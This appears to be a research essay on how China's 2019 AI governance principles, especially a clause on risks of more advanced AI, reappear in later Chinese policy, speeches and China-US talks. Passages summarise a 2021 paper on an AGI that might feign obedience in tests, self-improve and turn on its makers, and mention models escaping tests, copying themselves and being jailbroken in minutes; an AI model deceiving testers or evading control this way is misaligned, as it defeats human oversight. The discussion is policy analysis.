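In October 2023 China set out its position on how all countries should govern AI in the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative repeats almost half of the higher-level AI clause, including the aim that AI should always develop in a direction good for humankind, but omits the request for research on the risks of more advanced AI.

### The same phrases four years apart

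The English translations obscure most of the overlap between the 2019 principles and the *Global AI Governance Initiative*. The official translation of the Initiative, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to AI developing "in a way that is beneficial to human civilization", while China Daily's translation of the principles says AI will "always be beneficial for human society". The translations differ even where the Chinese phrase is identical, with "the rights and interests of humanity" in the ministry's version and "human rights" in China Daily's.

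The Chinese texts are much closer. The table compares phrases from the 2019 principles, signed by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, with their counterparts in the foreign ministry's 2023 Chinese text.

| Principle | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 以增进人类共同福祉为目标 (with the goal of increasing humankind's common well-being) | Identical |
| 1 | 以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提 (on the premise of ensuring social security and respecting humankind's rights and interests) | Identical |
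| 2 | Bias in 数据获取、算法设计、技术开发、产品研发和应用 (data acquisition, algorithm design, technology development, product development and application) | The same five stages, with a different word for "and" |
| 4 | 窃取、篡改、泄露和其他非法收集利用个人信息的行为 (theft, tampering, leaking and other illegal collection and use of personal information) | Identical |
| 5 | 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 (auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy) | Identical |
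| 7 | 具有广泛共识的国际人工智能治理框架和标准规范 (an international AI governance framework and standards with broad consensus) | The same without "international" |
| 8 | 敏捷治理 (agile governance) | Identical |
| 8, clause, first half | 对未来更高级人工智能的潜在风险持续开展研究和预判 (continuing research and advance judgement on the potential risks of future, more advanced AI) | No equivalent |
| 8, clause, second half | 确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展 (ensure that AI always develops in a direction good for humankind) | 确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类文明进步的方向发展 (… good for the progress of human civilisation) |

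The sentence in the last row is the closest match to the clause in any later Chinese statement covered here. Twenty of its 24 characters are the complete second half of the clause, in the same order. The drafters inserted only 文明进步, "progress of civilisation". That phrase also appears in the first principle of the 2019 text, where the committee wanted AI to serve 人类文明进步, the progress of human civilisation, so the new sentence looks like a combination of two parts of the older document.

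The 2023 sentence is also weak evidence that the clause originally ended with "humankind" rather than "society", which the English translations left in doubt. It has "human" in the same place as the surviving Chinese copy, but the drafters could have taken that word from the first principle along with the other four characters.

### What the copying proves

A single match would be weak evidence. Chinese officials can complete the phrase "develop in a direction that…" with almost any good thing, as Xi Jinping did in 2026 with "for the positive, for good". The list of four qualities is not conclusive either. Four words can be ordered in 24 ways, but "trustworthy" is a natural one to end on, which leaves six, so two groups that happened to pick the same four qualities could quite easily have put them in the same order.

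The longer matches are unlikely to be coincidences. Both texts use the same 22 characters about stealing personal information, list the same five stages at which bias can enter a system, and state the same premise about social security. The shared phrases also come from six of the eight principles. The Initiative almost certainly draws on the 2019 text, or on a later text that copied much of it.

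The drafters seem more likely to have worked from the 2019 text than from an intermediate document, because the borrowing is so broad, but no published drafting record settles this. If they used the 2019 text, they saw its request for research on higher-level AI and left it out. Otherwise, somebody else may have cut the request earlier, and the drafters may never have read it.

The Initiative also contains a sentence that appears word for word in the committee's 2021 Ethical Norms: 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence most likely reached China's AI safety framework through the Initiative, since the framework was written to implement it.

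None of this proves that the drafters shared the committee's interest in advanced AI, since they kept the general aim but left out the part about higher-level AI. In 2019, that aim was the purpose of the research on higher-level AI. In the 2023 text, it follows a commitment to put people first, and the next sentence is about using AI against climate change and biodiversity loss.

The omission doesn't prove that the drafters had rejected the idea either. The Initiative is addressed to governments, and much of it concerns sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI and access to technology. A request for research might have seemed too detailed for such a document, but that isn't a very good explanation, because the Initiative does mention the accuracy of data.

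The closest match to the missing half is a line in which the drafters asked countries to "pay close attention to technological advancements" and assess risks. In 2019 the committee had also wanted advance judgement (预判), and people can follow a technology closely without forming any view of what comes next. The drafters also wrote near the start that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee (难以预知). In 2019 that difficulty might have been the reason for doing the research.

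On control, though, the Initiative goes further than the clause. It tells organisations that research and develop AI to ensure that it always remains under human control, and to make it more explainable and predictable. This instruction appears in the same paragraph as agile governance, the clause's heading in 2019. It applies to systems that people are building now, whereas the clause called for the study of future systems. The Initiative has no penalties for companies that ignore the instruction.

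### The UN paper of 2022

China had used some of this language a year before the Initiative. On 16 November 2022, it submitted a paper on AI ethics to a Geneva meeting of parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, told the meeting that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable and should serve "the common well-being of all mankind", according to Xinhua (2022). The quoted phrase corresponds to the goal in the first of the 2019 principles.

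The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) also dealt with human control in research and development, according to the summary in the AGORA database. That summary is fairly weak evidence, because a machine wrote it and no editor had reviewed it. But the Initiative also makes the people who research and develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control, so the paper may have been a step between the Ethical Norms and the Initiative.

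At a weapons meeting, "human control" usually means that a person decides whom to attack. The paper was broader, covering international cooperation and the supervision, development and use of AI, according to Wang's China Daily report, *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (2022). Wang's summary mentions neither future AI nor loss of control, but it is only a few sentences long and could have left out a passing remark.

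### Bletchley

China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 is better evidence of concern about advanced AI than anything in the Initiative. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the declaration at an AI safety summit hosted by the United Kingdom. The declaration describes frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. The signatories accepted that such models could cause catastrophic harm and listed problems of control among the sources of risk. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety.

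The declaration covers all three subjects at least in part. The phrase "match or exceed" covers future systems, the passage on control comes close to loss of control, and the signatories wanted AI to be human-centric, although that is vaguer than keeping it under human control. The research network is also a fair equivalent of the half of the clause that calls for research on more advanced AI. China's own text, put forward about two weeks before it signed the declaration, had no such request.

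The signature is evidence of what China would accept, but much weaker evidence of what it would have written by itself. The hosts had made frontier AI the subject of the summit, and a government that wanted to take part in later discussions had a good reason to sign whether or not it was worried. Nothing in the declaration indicates that it drew on the 2019 clause, and British officials had plenty of their own sources for the idea that more capable AI might be dangerous.

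A Chinese official was free to choose what to emphasise in *We will work with global community on AI*, a Ministry of Foreign Affairs article from the following week. After introducing the summit, the official began describing China's vision with the growth of its AI industry, which had more than 4,300 companies in 2022 and was worth over 500 billion yuan. The official also wanted strict risk controls, which could apply to frontier AI but equally to a factory robot.

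### Shanghai in 2024 and 2025

The warnings were milder when China was the host. The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, issued at the World AI Conference in July 2024, called for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It also called for people to make decisions and supervise where AI is used to guard against AI's own risks, which is a limited form of human control. The declaration acknowledged that AI keeps evolving, but did not address the risks of more advanced systems or the possibility that people might lose control of them.

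China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference on 26 July 2025. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the plan's 13 points. Several are about growth through better infrastructure, more data, and the use of AI in farming, health care and education. The plan calls for AI to be "controllable", but it does not call for human control or mention loss of control or more advanced future AI.

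The tenth point, on safety, is nevertheless quite practical. China called for timely risk assessments, systems for testing AI, sharing of information about threats, ways to respond to emergencies, and investment in making AI easier to interpret. All of these would be useful if an advanced model started to behave strangely, but a government could also adopt them while concerned only about data leaks and faulty medical software.

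On the day of the plan's release, Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humanity should harness and control AI "regardless of how technology evolves". His remark covered human control and, by implication, future AI, both of which are missing from the plan. He didn't say what to do if control failed, but his remark makes it difficult to treat the plan as a full statement of what Chinese leaders thought that month.

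The Action Plan's drafters must have known that people worried about losing control of AI. Scientists who met in Shanghai that week, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, discussed evidence that AI systems deceive people. They wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release, and countries to agree on red lines that no developer may cross. China's own cybersecurity standards committee had described a loss of control ten months earlier. The drafters may have thought that the developing countries they were addressing cared more about access to AI, which is what most of the plan offers.

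China continued to use the Initiative as a reference text after these newer documents appeared. In November 2025 it sent the Initiative to a United Nations panel on science and technology as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), so the second half of the clause was still in use six years after the committee wrote it.

### Xi Jinping's keynote of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference in person and spoke about control more directly than the Action Plan had. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), had four main points, on innovation, security, culture and global governance. The second, on security, begins with a call for stronger awareness of risk and contains most of what he said about control.

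Xi said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He asked countries to take both "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, and to build four kinds of protection: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning, and emergency response. These were meant to prevent abuse and ensure that AI is always under human control. In the bilingual text on the website of Yunnan's foreign affairs office, the Chinese for that last phrase is the same 16 characters as in the Ethical Norms and the Initiative.

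The two kinds of risk also match two of the three classes in China's AI safety framework, where the second is usually translated as "derivative". Xi or his speechwriters probably took the terms from the framework, directly or through other officials. At the time, the framework classed loss of control as a derivative risk, so "secondary risks" may refer to something much worse than it sounds in English.

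Near the end, Xi mentioned loss of control (失控) by name. In the official English version, he says that, with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese is a little stronger. In it, he uses the pattern 越……越…… ("the more… the more…") to say that the faster AI advances, the more accurately people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control.

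This is probably the closest Xi came to the idea of the 2019 clause. He tied the need for precautions to the progress of the technology. By his rule, if this year's AI agents can work unsupervised for a day and next year's for a week, people should revise the safeguards sooner. Xi asked for measures, where the committee asked only for research in such a case, but he said nothing about studying systems that do not exist yet. "Measures" is also as vague as "research". It could mean a tested way of cutting off an agent's internet access, or another round of guidelines.

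In the Chinese text, Xi literally asked how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. The English version has him asking how to meet ethical challenges "through adaptive governance", which a reader might also take as a revival of agile governance, but the Chinese has no such term. The idea is similar, but the wording is not the committee's, so it adds no evidence of borrowing.

Straight after the line about human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. China had already objected, in an earlier submission to the United Nations on digital governance, to countries that inflate security problems to hold back other countries' economies and technology. China also opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology in the Initiative. Xi named no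 country, but American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China are the obvious target.

The two halves of the paragraph are in tension. Suppose a government refuses to export a powerful model because its tests show that the model can break into other computers and copy itself there. The government could say it was keeping AI under human control, as Xi asked, but a country that wanted the model could accuse it of overstretching national security, which Xi warned against. He gave no rule for telling a real danger from a pretext. That is normal for a speech, but negotiators would need one, because almost any restriction on advanced AI can be described either way.

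### How specialists read "controllability"

When DigiChina asked several specialists about the speech for its *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS gave three examples of what "controllability" (可控) can mean in Chinese AI policy: political control, cybersecurity, and a preference for technology made in China. A chatbot that never criticises the government is controllable in the first sense, but the company that made it may still not know how to stop an agent that has copied itself to other machines.

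"Loss of control" was newer, and Arcesati found it more interesting. Xi had already given a warning at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but it was about future technologies in general. His public speech in July was the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Arcesati thought the phrase was probably best understood as AI systems going wrong.

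Arcesati still doubted that China's leaders were worried about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The one hint she saw of such a worry was Xi's mention of "inherent" risks, which could include flaws in a model's design. But she also cited an essay, published in the party's leading theory journal the day before the speech, that seemed to favour a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. People could lose that kind of control gradually, without any machine acting against their instructions, for instance if doctors stopped checking a diagnostic program's results.

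Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focused more on where safety appeared in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it briefly, but this time Xi put it near the top. She linked the change to the quality of Chinese models. While they lagged behind American ones, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, officials have a reason to show foreign audiences that they are worried too. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and whether any action would follow.

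Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected practical results, most likely more pre-release testing of what models can do and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. But she noted that Xi was not ready to give up open-source AI, despite the safety concerns. Developers can't recall every copy of a model that anyone can download, so open release limits how much control a later rule could restore.

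Lu's and Schaefer's readings are compatible with Arcesati's doubts, because a government can test models strictly out of fear of cyberattacks, bad publicity or political embarrassment without ever thinking about alignment. Arcesati suggested watching whether the speech led to faster technical research on safety or only to tighter control of the industry. Faster safety research would be much closer to what the committee asked for in 2019.

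### A dialogue with two names

Talks between China and the United States give further evidence of what Chinese officials mean by control. The two governments held a round of talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct contact on AI safety then stopped until Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. During that visit, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

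Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said China and the United States should make AI contribute more to "the progress of human civilization", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The phrase also appears in the Initiative and in the first of the 2019 principles, but by 2026 it was so common in diplomatic language that its use does not show where Guo got it.

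The first round took place in September alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is routine diplomatic wording for meetings that don't break down. Xi then travelled to Washington, where he and Trump agreed on another round and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

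On 25 September Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement the next day called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The contents were almost the same, with both sides promising to discuss risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's own account doesn't support this, because its statement left the term out. When asked about the American term, the foreign ministry did not adopt it, but replied that China took it seriously and respected it, and that countries could keep discussing the matter and seek consensus as the technology developed, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*.

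The two titles refer to the same thing if Trump simply uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, as Stan's report describes it. The American agenda fits that reading. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Both subjects apply to models that companies already sell. China used "AI" in all its earlier statements, so its choice of the word here is not evidence that it refused to discuss machines far beyond human ability.

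On 2 October 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, about the next round of the China-US AI dialogue in November. The article cites people close to the Chinese negotiating team, who wanted both sides to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They also wanted rules for reporting incidents in which a model gets out of control or escapes, covering which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

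The 2019 clause had no definitions, but people involved in the talks were now saying that later cooperation would be impossible without a shared definition of major risk. Their definition would also depend on what a model does, such as escaping from a test, so nobody would have to decide first how intelligent it was. However, these sources were unnamed and spoke through a media account, and the United States had not published its own agenda.

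Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reported that on 29 September, days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. An incident channel could still work, since rivals can warn each other of accidents without accepting common rules. Shared definitions of unacceptable risk would be harder to separate from governing AI.

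Preparations nonetheless continued in November. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen and should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date of the next round as 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that after discussing risks in general, the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

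## The drafters' later work and other explanations

The higher-level AI clause could have had an effect even though later official drafters left out its first half, because the committee asked for research. A scientist might have read it and started a project, or a funding body might have used it to justify a grant. The committee's members could also have brought the idea to other institutions. But by 2023 concern about advanced AI had many other sources, and several of them fit the timing of China's later statements better than the 2019 clause does.

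### Whether anyone did the research

Fourteen months after the committee published its principles, Wang Yanyu wrote in *人工智能风险研究* (2020) that AI risk research was a field that urgently needed opening up. Wang, who works on science strategy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained that Chinese scholars mixed risk up with ethics and mostly looked at data, algorithms or information security. He wanted a separate discipline of "machine risk studies" (机器风险学), whose researchers would forecast what future AI might do in each field and draw up a roadmap of the risks.

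The committee had asked for much the same thing, but he wrote as if nobody had. Neither his text nor his 52 references mention the Governance Principles, although he discusses the Asilomar AI Principles and two Chinese reports on AI risk from 2018 and April 2019. He was unimpressed by ethical codes in general. More than 70 already existed, and he thought people treated them as mere encouragement because most set no firm limits or penalties.

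Wang was more precise than the committee about which future AI worried him. He dismissed the idea of a machine that wakes up and decides to control people as more philosophy than science. But he expected that someone would eventually build a system that forms its own goals and acts on them. He wrote that such a system was marked by 异化 (alienation) because its goals and behaviour had broken out of their original design. The State Council had used the same word for robots in its 2017 plan without explaining it, so his usage is slight evidence that the plan meant machines no longer serving human purposes.

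A committee member helped write the paper that comes closest to what the clause requested. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, asked what could go wrong if AGI arrived and what engineers could do about it. Huang Tiejun was one of the seven authors. So was Gao Wen, the computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI. They traced the danger to three sources:

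- Models that nobody can explain. If a diagnostic system reaches its answers for unknown reasons, doctors can estimate its reliability only from statistics and cannot check what else influenced it.
- Unreliable algorithms and hardware. A European rocket once failed because its hardware could not hold a number with so many digits.
- Uncontrollable autonomy. An AGI might set the rules for its own development, improve itself repeatedly and end up far beyond human understanding. The authors linked this to machines becoming conscious.

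They proposed to assess an AGI's capability, motivation and behaviour. The critical point for capability is when a machine can design AI without human help. On motivation, they asked whether an AGI would keep obeying people once it had surpassed them. They admitted that its behaviour in early tests would be weak evidence of its later reliability, because an AGI could change its behaviour to suit its circumstances. It might shut down on command in a thousand laboratory tests only because refusing would get it switched off for good. Five years later, China's AI safety framework listed the deception of testers by models among the inherent risks of AI.

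Their remedies included limits on a system's actions, a monitor that can interrupt it, and common technical standards. They warned that the default result of an "intelligence explosion" would "inevitably be catastrophic", and wanted people to keep following AGI's development and adjust their strategies as it progressed. This work is almost exactly the continuing research on the potential risks of more advanced AI that the committee had requested.

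It is much harder to show that the clause prompted the paper. Liu and colleagues do not mention the Governance Principles in their text, even where they review what others had done about AGI safety, citing OpenAI, an American commission and the EU's expert group. Several of their main ideas, including the "treacherous turn" at which a strong AI stops obeying, come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They also wrote, two years after the clause, that Chinese universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the safety of AGI. One of them had helped draft the clause and would probably have noticed if it had set off a wave of research.

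The missing citation is weak evidence in Huang's case, since engineers seldom cite policy statements and he hardly needed to read his own committee's document to learn about the subject. Wang's silence is stronger evidence, because he was surveying the field that the committee wanted people to work on.

The funding is more suggestive of a connection. It came from Chinese Academy of Engineering project 2019-ZD-01, which, judging by its number, presumably began in the same year as the clause. But the project was about AI safety and 自主可控 (independent and controllable), a phrase Chinese officials commonly use for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so the academy could have approved it with imported chips in mind. The academy could also have approved it before June 2019, so the number alone does not establish a connection.

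More research followed, most of it after 2022. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a procedure for managing the risks of the most advanced models, with test results for Chinese and foreign ones. The laboratory used testing software from the UK's AI safety institute, according to the AI Frontiers commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. This was the kind of work the clause had called for, and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had sat on the governance committee as an executive of JD.com.

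### What the members did next

Zeng Yi remained the most outspoken of the drafters on advanced AI. As a member of the governance committee, he signed *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, a June 2023 essay from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. In it, he distinguished two threats to human survival. He warned that AGI and superintelligence might one day regard people as people regard ants, and that existing AI, which does not understand life and death, could make a fatal mistake before anyone noticed.

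Zeng considered the danger from existing AI more pressing. A researcher who took the 2019 clause literally and studied only "higher-level" AI would have missed that danger. Zeng called for thorough research, as the committee had, but added a method, "extreme and stress testing". He also called for a global committee on AI safety.

He also gained more platforms for this view. He joined the AI committee of China's national body on science and technology ethics in 2020, according to BrainCog, and later the United Nations advisory body on AI. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that July he briefed the UN Security Council. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models.

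In February 2026 Zeng argued for slowing the development of superintelligence in an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily published excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views are not necessarily its own. Developers currently teach models human preferences largely by having people rate their answers and training the models to produce more of what people liked. Zeng expected this method to fail with superintelligence. He wanted safety to come first even if that made models less capable.

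In the published excerpts, Zeng cited the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and did not mention the 2019 principles. He is the person most likely to have brought the clause's idea to the committee, so he had more reason than most to remember it. He may have found it more useful to cite a text that China's president had announced.

In May 2024 Xue Lan, the committee's chair, and about two dozen co-authors published an article on extreme AI risks in the journal Science. They proposed three measures that the 2019 clause lacked. First, rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Second, large technology companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Third, developers would have to show that their plans kept the risks within acceptable limits.

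The *Science* article warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and that this could end in human extinction. The Chinese translation, in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), includes the extinction warning but omits a request for whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It is hard to tell how much Xue contributed to the article. Three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, led it, and people sometimes sign such articles because they agree with the main point.

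By July 2026 Xue was saying similar things in an interview with People's Daily, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. He sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. He called loss of control the most concerning and said it had already begun to emerge. He insisted that people must keep ultimate control of AI. He said nobody could know how capable AI might become if it began to improve itself without engineers, and that people must avoid reaching that stage.

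The newspaper published the interview at the end of July, about two weeks after Xi Jinping's keynote on AI, so the interview cannot have influenced the speech. Xue also praised Xi's foresight in the interview, and he may partly have been explaining the official line. The Science article is better evidence of his own views, because he signed it two years before Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control in public.

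In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Huang was then dean, held a full day of talks on the safety of the most advanced AI. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) lists the academy's dean among the senior figures who spoke publicly about the subject that year. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Zhou argued that research should urgently shift towards safety. Gao Wen called AGI a distant possibility at the same event. This is consistent with his paper, because he can think a disaster would be severe without thinking it is close.

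These men had access to officials. Xue is a counsellor to the State Council, according to his Schwarzman College profile, and Sheehan notes that academics in China often have more say in policy than their American counterparts. But no public record shows an official changing a text because one of them asked.

### The AI Safety and Development Association

The members' clearest joint achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they and others launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. China presents it as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. AI Frontiers names seven of its leaders, three of whom (Xue, Zeng and Zhou) were on the seven-member committee of 2019.

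Xue's role seems the most central. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, his university, and the institute he heads there co-hosted the launch, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Zeng had announced his own Chinese AI safety network in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the Chinese name the association later took. Several groups were competing at the time to become China's official institute, and the organisers ended up with a coalition that included most of the strong candidates.

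Their launch document called for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, more investment in safety research, and "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten human existence. The Chinese version mentions only early warning (预警), not thresholds. Setting a threshold requires deciding in advance what result would be alarming, so the English text is stricter. The organisers also put "safety" before "development" in the association's English name and after it in the Chinese one.

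So far the association mostly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues found no website in Chinese and no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year. The association's member institutions test models, but the association itself does not. An official of China's economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it, though how closely is still unclear.

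The association gives three of the committee's members a recognised role in speaking for China on catastrophic risk. It is much weaker evidence for the clause, because the idea of such an institute came from abroad. Chinese scientists began to discuss one openly only after Britain and the United States had set up theirs. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they liked the idea when responding to Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk.

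### Other causes of the official positions

The arrival of large language models best explains the timing. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, extreme risks were marginal in Chinese policy debate, and the first AI regulations dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Within months of the release, senior scientists were discussing catastrophe in public. In Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also says the debate took off after ChatGPT.

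Better models, which were not available to the 2019 committee, also help explain what officials later wrote. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI safety framework covered catastrophic risks and open-source models more fully than the first. Chinese companies were by then producing open-source models in large numbers. Singer and colleagues suggest that China's leaders may worry more about dangers from models made in China than about those from foreign products that most Chinese people cannot use.

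However, the models alone don't determine what a government says about them. Officials in Washington could see the same systems in early 2025, yet President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI, and Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". ChatGPT also came too late to explain the 2021 Ethical Norms, in which the governance committee had already demanded that AI always remain under human control.

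Foreign summits and joint statements gave Chinese experts a reason to organise. Singer and colleagues think the invitation to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the international statement on extinction made AI safety a more legitimate policy subject in China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely resemble the ones developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The resemblance and timing are much better evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced these companies than anything that connects the companies to the 2019 clause.

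Chinese experts also helped develop these ideas. Xue helped write the Science article, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao helped lead the work on it and convened regular meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The exchange had begun by 2019, when the committee's wording probably drew in part on the Asilomar AI Principles by way of the Beijing AI Principles. Foreign influence therefore competes with the clause as an explanation for developments after 2022, but it probably also shaped the clause itself.

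Much of the vocabulary came from the Communist Party's security doctrine. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety and security, so officials can use the same phrase for the risk that a model might escape its developers' control and the risk that a chatbot criticises the government. For years, Party leaders had wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and sovereign control.

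The doctrine also explains the form policy took. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system of AI safety supervision in a five-year policy document. They put it in a passage on public security that also covers food, medicines, epidemics and disaster relief. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI and asked for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which are all familiar from flood management in China. Xi repeated the list in his July 2026 keynote and added laws to it.

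The Party takes floods and epidemics seriously, so treating AI like them makes official worry about large-scale accidents more believable, but it does not show which accidents the leaders had in mind. An official explanation of the 2024 document listed risks to jobs, privacy and international norms. A provincial official then wrote in People's Daily that the country needed research on "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models. Ministry staff could have used either text as a guide.

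Diplomatic interest is the strongest explanation for what China did abroad. Chinese officials have often said they fear that other countries will write the rules without them. China gave up little by signing the Bletchley Declaration, which placed no new duties on anyone, and it kept its place in international talks. Singer and colleagues think the government supports the AI Safety and Development Association mainly for the same reason.

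Diplomacy explains why China wanted to be heard on AI, but a wish to lead does not by itself explain warnings about loss of control. What China said depended on its audience. The 2025 Action Plan, addressed largely to developing countries, does not mention loss of control.

### The view that it is mostly signalling

A harsher reading is that the safety language is there for show. Official documents contain many lines that nobody means to act on, and a sentence on future risks takes little effort to include and gives officials something to point to later if something goes wrong. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, gives two further reasons for doubt. The Party's political aims come first and limit what companies and scientists can do. The group also argues that some of what the Chinese state means by safety is unsafe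 by the standards of freer societies.

The China Media Project also compared China's statements about AI with its products. Its writers got past a model's safeguards in five minutes, while the British safety institute had reported that some models withstood such attempts for up to seven hours. They asked why a country so keen on regulating AI was behind on such a basic problem. This is a fair point about Chinese companies, but the comparison is a little harsh. The British institute also said that open-source models are particularly hard to protect, whoever makes them, and a model that gives users forbidden advice is a different problem from one that resists being switched off.

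The record on voluntary promises gives the sceptics more support. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also incomplete. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, signed the domestic commitments in 2024 but was not among the signatories of the renewed version the next year.

The best evidence that China wasn't only trying to impress other governments is that its strongest warnings appeared in a domestic technical document. If impressing them had been the only aim, officials would have put the warnings in the 2025 Action Plan and left them out of technical documents at home. They did nearly the opposite, including the loss-of-control scenario in the domestic framework of 2024. That framework also had an English version, but a standards committee is an unlikely channel for a publicity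 campaign.

This reply does not establish that the leaders are sincere. Several Chinese agencies want to be in charge of AI, and a warning about loss of control also helps an agency argue for more power. *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), an interview with Sheehan for the same media project, presents officials as coming to terms with AI's existential capabilities, but says only that attitudes "may be" at a turning point. Sheehan thought the events of 2023 could reflect either genuine concern or geopolitical manoeuvring.

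Actions that harmed China's own interests would be better evidence than another paragraph in a declaration, which would be almost no evidence at all. If regulators delayed a profitable model because it had failed a test for deception, signalling would be a poor explanation, since the delay would hurt a Chinese company in a race that China's leaders badly want to win.

Official language can have effects even if it is insincere, so the sceptics may be right about why an official approved a sentence and still underestimate what other people can do with it. Once officials have said that AI must always remain under human control, a scientist who wants money for safety research can quote them. Zeng similarly used the Global AI Governance Initiative to argue for caution.

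### Causing a position or sharing its cause

The higher-level AI clause came before China's later positions on the same subject, but it may not have caused them. Both could result from the concerns of a small group of experts whom the government kept consulting.

The two claims differ on what would have happened if somebody had cut the clause in the last round of editing in June 2019. If the clause caused the later positions, some of them would have been weaker or come later. If the clause and the positions only share a cause, very little would have changed. In 2018 Zeng had already recommended planning for superintelligence, and would presumably have continued to. Xue was a prominent policy scholar and could still have co-written the Science article. Standards drafters would still have read about models that escape from test environments.

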